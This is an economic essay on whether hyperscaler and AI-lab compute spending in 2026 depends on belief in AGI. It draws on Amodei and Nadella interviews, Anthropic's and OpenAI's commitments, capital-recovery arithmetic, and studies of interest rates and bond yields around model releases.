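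At that rate, a company that sells $13 million of a certain kind of AI work this year would get $1 million for the same amount of work next year. Its profit margin may not fall, because its own costs may be falling just as fast. But even if half of the price is profit in both years, its profit drops from $6.5 million to $500,000 unless customers buy more.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft expects customers to buy more as prices fall. In *Satya Nadella*, he told Patel in February 2025 that this had happened when computing moved to the cloud. He said Microsoft had sold few servers in India, but found many more customers there once they could rent a fraction of one. His argument is stronger for some kinds of work than others. Cheaper programming may lead firms to order software they would not have bought at the old price, while a dental practice with a fixed number of patients needs only so many phone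 calls answered.

A second reply, from Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, is that the leading labs' own models also keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A lab can therefore match the ability of a free, downloadable rival at low cost. That may help it keep the customers people often expect it to lose to free models, but if it keeps them by cutting prices, most of the gain still goes to the customers.

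The labs could instead earn their profits from the newest abilities, which no cheap model has yet. Roodman's figures track the cost of reaching a fixed score, so they do not cover these abilities. Amodei gave the example of a model that tells a drug company to move one part of a molecule, advice that might be worth tens of millions of dollars, while advice on restarting a computer might be worth a few cents. Earlier in the interview, Patel had argued that a lab can charge only for its model's advantage over the alternatives, so the lab would have to stay ahead forever.

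Staying ahead is expensive. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $1 billion training a model, which then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But in the same year the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion. He expects companies to become profitable when training costs stop growing so fast, which must happen eventually because compute has been tripling every year and the economy cannot grow at that rate.

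To explain why competition would not then remove the profit, Amodei cited the Cournot model, a standard theory of markets with few sellers. Each company chooses how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. Suppose the most eager customer would pay $40 for an hour's worth of AI work, others would pay steadily less, and each hour costs $4 to supply. With n identical companies the price is 4 + 36/(n + 1) dollars:

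| Companies | Price per hour | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22.00 | $18.00 |
| 3 | $13.00 | $9.00 |
| 10 | $7.27 | $3.27 |
| Any number above one, in a price war | $4.00 | None |

The Cournot model fits an industry in which companies have to order data centres years ahead, because no company can take all of a rival's customers without the capacity to serve them. It fits much less well if companies have built too much, because a company with idle chips gains from any sale priced above its running costs and so has a reason to undercut its rivals. The third premise is therefore most likely to fail when many companies act on the fifth.

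Amodei accepts one exception to his argument. If AI models can build AI models, that ability might spread until "there's no moat around anything at all", in AI or in any other industry. He thinks this would happen long after the country of geniuses arrives. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already trying to automate AI research, hoping to gain from it. The same automation could help a newcomer that has compute but lacks expertise, removing one of the barriers that Amodei expects to limit the number of companies.

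According to Hanna and Bender, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicts that AI will "crash wages" and bring the cost of producing another unit of consumer goods close to zero. If he is right, $60 trillion is the wrong starting figure, because it is the price of human work before machines can do it. A company can charge close to that price only while few others sell the same thing.

### Whether early compute stays valuable

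Buying compute early gives a lab a better model and the capacity to serve customers. The improvement in the model is smaller than the dollar amounts make it seem. Amodei pointed out that raising a lab's training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by only 1.4. Each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so each gain costs more than the last. Patel answered that even a small lead matters if the alternative is falling behind a rival that spends a trillion dollars. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but thought such a rival might go bankrupt first.

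A leading model can also be easy to copy. In a second interview with Patel, also titled *Satya Nadella*, from November 2025, Nadella said that model companies might suffer a "winner's curse". A company could do all the hard, innovative work, only for its model to be copied and leave it competing with a cheap equivalent. He expects that a capable open model will always be available, and thinks that large business customers will insist on having several suppliers. Microsoft would do well in such a market because it sells computing capacity and office software, but his point about suppliers matches how companies already buy cloud services.

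Chips lose value as better ones come out. Nadella told Patel that the next generation would need so much more power and cooling in the same space that he did not want to build every data centre to one specification. Microsoft therefore builds in stages. A company that bought everything at once would have to put the new chips in buildings designed for the old ones, or do without them.

Golub's point that better software improves chips people already own is a good reply to part of this. Much of the fall in the price of AI comes from software, so an old chip can run this year's cheaper models, and its value does not fall 13-fold in a year. Its loss of value depends more on how much better new chips are and whether there are enough of them.

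Early buyers of compute do best if it is scarce later. Nadella expected a glut. In February 2025 he said that companies and countries would build too much, and that he was "thrilled" to be leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028 because he thought prices would come down. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. So far, early buyers have done better than those who waited for prices to fall, though the period Nadella named does not start until 2027.

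### Being right about AGI a year too early

Even if the earlier premises are true, a lab can go bankrupt if revenue arrives late. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy far more compute if he really expected a country of geniuses within a few years. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He thought trillions of dollars of revenue could come one or two years after the first such system, or five at the very most.

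His example starts with Anthropic's revenue, which was about $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take one or two years to build and reserve, so Anthropic would have to order its compute for 2027 in advance. It could order $1 trillion of compute a year, but the commitment would last about five years and come to $5 trillion. If revenue then reached only $800 billion a year, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company.

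Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, put the point in the headline, that with forecasts off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt". A comparison with a smaller order shows why. In another of Amodei's simplified examples, a lab that pays $100 billion for compute, and uses half of it for training, can serve up to $150 billion of sales. On those terms, an order of $200 billion a year supports at most $300 billion of sales. The table leaves out all other costs:

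| Growth in demand | Demand at the end of 2027 | Result with $1 trillion of compute a year | Result with $200 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | Breaks even | $100 billion profit |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion loss | $50 billion profit |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion loss | $100 billion loss |

With the smaller order, the lab turns away $700 billion of business if demand grows tenfold each year. It may lose those customers to a rival permanently, which is the danger Pichai and Zuckerberg have in mind. But it makes money in two of the three cases, and investors might cover its $100 billion loss in the third.

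A high chance of success does not solve this problem. Suppose a lab is certain that demand will reach $1 trillion a year, but thinks 2027, 2028 and 2029 equally likely. If it orders chips for 2027, it has a two in three chance of running out of money before the demand arrives, unless somebody lends it enough to wait. It could rent its spare chips to others, but if other labs had made the same mistake, it would find few customers.

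Patel objected that a system that really was a country of geniuses would not have to wait for a bank or a drug company to adopt it, because it could start its own companies. Amodei replied that even a perfect cure has to go through trials, factories and regulators. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and polio still survives in a few places after decades of vaccination. His answer is convincing for medicine but less so for software, which a lab could write and sell within weeks. Patel suspected that Amodei's caution was that of someone who expected trillions in revenue to be ten years away. Amodei denied it, and the arithmetic supports him, because a one-year delay is enough to make the large order ruinous.

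Amodei also argued that the industry was spending in line with his forecast. He estimated that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that comes to between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion a year. Epoch AI put Anthropic's own spending on compute at close to $40 billion on an annual basis in the third quarter of 2026, a small fraction of the trillion dollars' worth that Amodei declined to order. But if every buyer were as careful as he was, nobody would order trillions of dollars of compute before the revenue was in sight. His forecast for the industry can hold only if sales grow very fast or other companies take the risk that he refused.

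The fifth premise therefore holds for only some buyers. A company that earns $100 billion a year from advertising can lose that much on data centres and try again. A lab that depends on outside money may not recover from such a loss, so building too much can be worse for it than building too little.

### Nadella's growth test

Microsoft spends heavily on data centres, but Nadella rejects AGI as a guide to how much to spend. He told Patel in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare they had reached AGI, and proposed 10 per cent world economic growth as the test instead. GeekWire (2025) reports that later that year he applied the same figure to the developed world and compared it to the peak of the Industrial Revolution.

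Patel applied the test to Microsoft's own spending. Growth of 10 per cent in a $100 trillion economy would add $10 trillion a year, so he asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion if Nadella thought such growth possible. Nadella accepted the logic but said that supply and demand have to meet at some point. He watches the revenue Microsoft earns from running AI models, and wants evidence that past investment has produced sales before he invests more. When Patel mentioned that railway builders had not waited for ticket sales, Nadella answered that "a lot of money" had been lost.

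Nadella repeated the concern at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reports that he warned AI could become a speculative bubble unless its use spreads beyond big technology companies and rich countries. Angelo (2026) adds that he was worried about growth that comes only from investment. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody later uses it.

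Ten per cent growth comes too late as a test for investors, because the companies that supply the compute would have ordered it years before statisticians measured the growth. Nadella's working rule of comparing each round of spending with the revenue from the last one is much more usable. But a company following it would hold back just before a sudden jump in what AI can do, which is the event that believers in AGI want to be ready for.

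Hanna and Bender reject the second premise entirely. They argue that AGI does not refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive, and that the term's vagueness helps executives collect billions in investment without answering for the results. Their description of chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words, is less convincing now than it was in June 2025, given how far scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen. Their point about vagueness is still a good one, because nobody can show that a company failed to deliver AGI if it never defined the term, whereas an investor can check whether it met a revenue target.

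### OpenAI's statement that it does not want to automate everything

On 8 June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", calling it unfulfilling and dangerous. They want people to keep setting directions, making trade-offs and deciding what is worth doing. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* notes that OpenAI filed confidential paperwork that same day to sell shares to the public, and suggests the statement may have been partly public relations.

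The statement is compatible with both the worked example, in which AI does only a tenth of the world's work, and the charter, which refers to "most" economically valuable work, not all of it. The same document lists an automated AI researcher and faster economic growth among OpenAI's three main goals, so the company still aims to automate a great deal of work.

It fits less well with the largest estimates of what AI is worth. GATE's $25 trillion depends on machines eventually doing every task, and in the task model the last few per cent of work account for most of the possible gain in output. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and people keep the job of deciding what is worth doing, which takes 5 per cent of all working time, output can rise at most 20-fold. That would still be far more than enough to repay any data centre now being built. But an investor who expects unlimited growth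 is relying on full automation, which OpenAI has said it does not want.

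## How much of the spending depends on belief in AGI

A trillion dollars' worth of AI equipment could pay for itself if it brought in less than 1 per cent of the world's wage bill each year, and earning that much would not require AGI. Spending a trillion dollars every year would be much harder to justify, and the largest companies may start doing so in 2027.

### Money spent and money promised

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. The companies have not given figures for 2027, only phrases such as Amazon's "meaningfully more", but Fitzgerald thinks a combined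 $1 trillion is likely.

They have promised even larger sums. At the end of September, Google had committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies, and had $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that had not begun. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) ("Five technology giants commit over $3 trillion to data centres and other areas in coming years") puts the total at nearly eight times the figure a year earlier.

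OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The two figures may not cover quite the same spending.

| Company | Already spent | Promised or planned |
|---|---|---|
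| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | At least $205 billion more by the end of 2026 |
| Google alone | $132 billion in the same months | $1,076 billion over many years |
| OpenAI | $34 billion in 2025, including all costs | $856 billion from 2026 to 2030 |
| Anthropic | $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including all costs | $895 billion, almost all by 2045 |

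The figure for OpenAI's past spending comes from *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It is higher than the $21 billion implied by the company's cash burn, probably because it includes non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares.

Adding up the last column would count some equipment twice. If Anthropic promises to rent chips from Google, and Google promises to buy those chips from a manufacturer, both promises appear in the table.

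### When Anthropic's bills fall due

Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its third quarter, when it took in $16.956 billion. Spreading the payments over many years makes the total more manageable. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the company owes $69.8 billion in the first 12 months, which is about one year's revenue at that rate. It owes $447.5 billion through 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is in agreements that include a right to terminate or that start only if certain conditions are met, but contracts without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

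The amount due through 2030 averages about $105 billion a year. If compute takes half of revenue, Anthropic needs to average about $210 billion a year in sales, roughly three times its current rate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter. Three more quarters at that rate would triple revenue, but growth was 144 per cent the quarter before, so it is slowing quickly.

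### Who bears the risk

Anthropic's customers bear very little of the risk. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract. Some of its own compute contracts, however, are "take-or-pay", which means it must pay even for capacity it does not use.

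Money from shareholders backs those contracts. In November, Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The new money and the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available in September, which included a credit line, would together cover about two years of average compute payments if sales stopped completely.

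Suppliers share the risk when they invest in their customers. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and can invest up to $5 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can borrow money from Amazon and spend it there. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a large buyer and much of its investment.

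Lenders and landlords also carry some of the risk. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a planned debt deal of about $36 billion, in which a company set up for the purpose would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would own used chips. The chip designer Broadcom would reportedly guarantee part of the chips' resale value for the lenders who are repaid first, leaving the others more exposed. Meta will put up 20 per cent of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects and rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

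OpenAI also relies on partners to finance much of the building. It expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. That is far less than its $856 billion compute plan, partly because of this financing.

The cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits with plenty to spare. But the four largest companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Google had already announced plans to raise $80 billion, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June.

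### What a trillion dollars has to earn

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on equipment that lasts five years, and their investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. The equal yearly payment that would give them this is:

payment = C × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

C is the cost, i is the yearly return and n is the number of years. With these figures, the payment is about $264 billion a year. The owners need that much left after running costs such as electricity and staff. If those costs take half of revenue, the owners need about $528 billion of revenue a year.

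OpenAI expects about $36 billion of revenue in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Together that is $104 billion, a fifth of what the equipment would have to bring in. Other companies also sell AI, so the actual share is higher. But the rent that the two labs pay to cloud companies does not count as extra revenue, because that money comes from the labs' own customers or investors.

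The answer also depends on how long the assets last. In the third quarter, about 65 per cent of Google's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which Google expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which it expects to last between seven and 40 years. If $1 trillion of spending were split the same way and the data centres lasted 20 years, the revenue needed would fall to about $380 billion.

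Revenue of $528 billion is about 0.9 per cent of a $60 trillion wage bill. However, customers buy AI partly because it is cheaper than people, so the work it replaces would have cost more than $528 billion in wages. If AI costs 40 per cent of the human wage for the same work, it must do 2.2 per cent of the world's paid work to bring in that revenue.

Spending $1 trillion every year raises the requirement fivefold, because the owners then have five years' worth of equipment to pay for at once. They need about $2.6 trillion a year:

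| Price of AI work compared with wages | Share of paid work needed if companies spend $1 trillion once | Share needed if they spend it every year |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 4% | 22% | 110% |

The bottom right figure is above 100 per cent, so at 4 per cent of the wage, AI could do every paid job in the world and still not earn enough. Customers would have to buy much more work than people are now paid to do. They might, since people already find many new uses for cheap software. A company that can charge 40 per cent of the wage needs AI to do only about a tenth of all work, far below the threshold in OpenAI's charter. The spending therefore depends on price competition as much as on AI's ability.

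### Four explanations for the spending

Companies might spend this much because they believe in AGI, because customers already want more AI than they can supply, or because they are afraid of falling behind. Hanna and Bender suggest a fourth reason, that talk of AGI helps executives raise money. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
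| Belief in AGI | Orders far beyond present sales, and larger orders after major advances |
| Present demand | Full data centres, and orders that rise and fall with sales |
| Fear of rivals | Companies that match one another's spending and would cut back together |
| Raising money | More talk of AGI when a company needs investors, with outsiders carrying the risk |

There is good evidence of present demand. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, and the company bought extra compute on short contracts that it says cost "significantly more" than long ones, which a company with idle chips would not do. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also reports strong cloud growth at both companies. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity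 from other companies.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, so about four fifths of the money went towards products that did not exist yet. Some of that research protects present sales, because customers who can leave at any time will do so if a rival's model is better. Even so, most of Anthropic's spending on compute is based on what it expects its models to become, rather than on present demand.

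Demand for the cloud companies' services comes partly from the same expectation. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. It can pay only if its sales keep growing, which probably requires its models to keep improving. Amazon can treat Anthropic's commitment to it as an ordinary order from a fast-growing customer, and so build data centres because of a belief about AI that its own managers do not hold.

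The managers don't advertise a belief in AGI. Fitzgerald counted executives' mentions of "superintelligence" in October earnings calls and found none at Amazon or Google. Amazon predicted that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Meta said that its Muse models are expensive to run but that it expects to make them more than ten times as efficient within a year. Both forecasts are ambitious, but neither requires AI that can do most human work. Executives may avoid the word "superintelligence" because shareholders find it off-putting, so its absence is only weak evidence of what they believe.

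OpenAI talks about AGI far more, yet its financial plan is modest by the standard of its charter. The July presentation projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times the figure for 2026 but about 0.6 per cent of the world's wage bill. An investor could believe every number and still think AGI was decades away. Investors do have to believe that models will get much better, since it is hard to see customers paying ten times as much for the current ones.

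The timing of orders gives little support to the idea that news about AGI drives them. Between January and July, the four largest cloud companies raised their combined forecast for 2026 from about $640 billion to between $720 and $745 billion. OpenAI released Astra and announced "the AGI era" in September, but the cloud companies' combined forecast in October was almost the same as in July. OpenAI had enlarged its compute plan before the release. This is weak evidence, because nobody can design and power a new data centre in a few weeks. The companies' figures for 2027 will be more informative.

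Court records show that fear of rivals mattered from the start. In a May 2015 email released in Musk's lawsuit, Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In June 2019, a month before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella that comparing the company's abilities with Google's had made him "very, very worried". His email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* quotes Nadella describing the same pressure in 2025, when he predicted that "everybody's going to race".

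Fear of rivals cannot fully explain the spending, because a company that thought AI was worthless would be happy to let its rivals waste their money on it. At least one company has to believe AI will be valuable. Fear then leads each company to respond to the others' orders, so a few believers with large budgets could raise spending across the whole industry.

The idea that companies promote AGI to raise money fits the labs better than the cloud companies. OpenAI needs outside money every year, and a tenfold rise in revenue sounds cautious next to a prediction that AI will automate the economy. The big cloud companies have mostly spent their own cash, and they gain nothing by deceiving themselves. Anthropic's contracts also suggest that the labs' talk of AGI is not purely cynical, because a company that privately expected AI to stall would avoid owing hundreds of billions of dollars for unused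 capacity. But a sincere belief can still help a company raise money. We can't measure how much it helps, because we don't know what investors would have paid if they hadn't heard about AGI.

On this evidence, most of the spending depends on the belief that models will keep improving fast and that customers will pay several times as much for them, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI will arrive. Belief in AGI matters most for research spending at the labs and for anyone who plans to keep spending a trillion dollars a year while prices collapse.

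### What interest rates should do before AGI

If investors in general expected AGI soon, the prices of assets unrelated to AI companies might reflect it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose watching real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to pay lenders higher rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, which pushes rates up too.

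A standard formula called the Ramsey rule expresses the argument:

r = δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. θ (theta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. δ (delta) is the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later, including the chance that they will not live to see it. If δ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, growth of 1 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent. At the 30 per cent growth that Chow and colleagues use to define AI that transforms the economy, the real rate is 31 per cent.

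Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, and found that expected growth and real interest rates tend to rise together. In the forum post that preceded the paper, they pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either such AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

Real rates on ten-year US government bonds were still around 2 per cent in 2025. That is a good reason to think investors were not sure of explosive growth, but it doesn't exclude a moderate chance. Suppose consumption grows by 1 per cent a year for five years and then either continues as before or grows by 30 per cent a year for another five. With the same δ and θ, a ten-year bond would pay:

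| Chance of explosive growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| Certain | 15.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because savers care most about having money in the scenario in which they stay relatively poor. Nobody can observe δ directly. If it were 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of explosive growth would also produce a rate of about 2 per cent.

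### Objections to the interest-rate argument

An investor who expects AGI soon may have no good way to profit from low interest rates. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that a bet on rising rates ties up money until it is no longer useful, because by then the investor will be either dead or too rich to need it. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices reflect what investors know.) The sensible response would be to spend more now, but tens of millions of people would have to do so before rates moved. This objection is weaker if rates would rise years before AGI, since an investor could then collect the winnings while money was still useful.

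Even when growth makes people richer, they may value extra money more than the simple formula assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If AI brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, a rich person in 2040 may value an extra dollar as much as a poorer person does today, and would keep saving. They also accept that greater uncertainty about the future can lower rates, because people save more in case things go badly.

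The most serious objection is that AGI's effect on interest rates depends on who gets the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent but lowers the safe interest rate to nearly zero. If most of the new wealth goes to people who own shares, workers who fear for their wages may still want to save in safe bonds. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), belief in such AI instead pushed rates up well before any breakthrough. Because reasonable assumptions can make rates rise or fall, a low interest rate is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

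### How bond yields respond to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields changed when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

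Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, changes in yields were smaller and could have been due to chance. For all 30 releases together, the result is still statistically significant after correcting for the number of bonds tested if the period covers 15 trading days either side of each release, but not if it covers 30 trading days either side. This is reasonable evidence that investors react to AI progress, though 30 releases is a small sample and many other things moved bond prices in those weeks.

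The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. In the simplest model, an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. The first interpretation is hard to accept, because 30 such releases would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth.

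Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations, including Maresca's, for how yields could fall even if investors expect faster growth. For example, AI profits might go to rich households that save much of their income and buy safe assets with it. Kung and Paron also question the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, and their related research suggests that AI could improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer.

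*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rise around the release of open models, which anyone can download, and fall around the release of closed ones. That would make sense if investors expected open models to spread the gains widely and closed ones to concentrate them, but the result could also reflect the small number of releases. None of these studies shows that investors expect AGI by a particular date. They also can't show whether investors have the charter's definition in mind, because a model that only changes how income is shared could also move yields.

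### Who loses if AGI comes late

Investors can be right about AI and still lose money if demand arrives late, because computer chips have a short useful life. The $1 trillion of equipment needs to earn $264 billion a year for five years after running costs. If it earns nothing for the first two years and the full amount for the remaining three, the earnings are worth only about $540 billion at the start, and the investors have lost nearly half their money. They would soon have to buy new chips to profit from the later demand, though the buildings and power connections would still be useful.

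The labs would be in trouble first, because they owe fixed amounts but their customers have not committed to fixed spending. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, its commitments due through 2030 would exceed all of its sales. It could use its exit rights, renegotiate or sell spare capacity, but other labs would probably be selling capacity too. Shareholders would lose next. CBS News reported that OpenAI was worth $852 billion in June, and that value depends on years of growth that would not happen.

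Suppliers and lenders would then discover how much of their demand came from the labs. Google could use some of the chips for its search and advertising businesses, but a company whose only assets are chips leased to one lab would have no other use for them. Customers might benefit, because owners of idle data centres would sell computing at almost any price above the cost of electricity. Cheap computing could also help later companies build the AI that the first investors had tried to fund.

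Workers and taxpayers outside the industry have less at stake than one might expect from the headline sums. Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. Those shares equal about $90 billion and $180 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. The effect is small because most of the money buys imports, so if orders fell, foreign chip and equipment makers would bear much of the loss.

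A crash could still do more damage than the boom did good. Households that feel poorer after a fall in share prices spend less, and lenders with bad debts cut off borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and that share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI. In December 2025 it cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt. If a data centre turns out not to be needed, the shareholders who paid for it lose their investment, but if a bank or an insurer lent the money, its depositors, policyholders and other borrowers may be affected as well.
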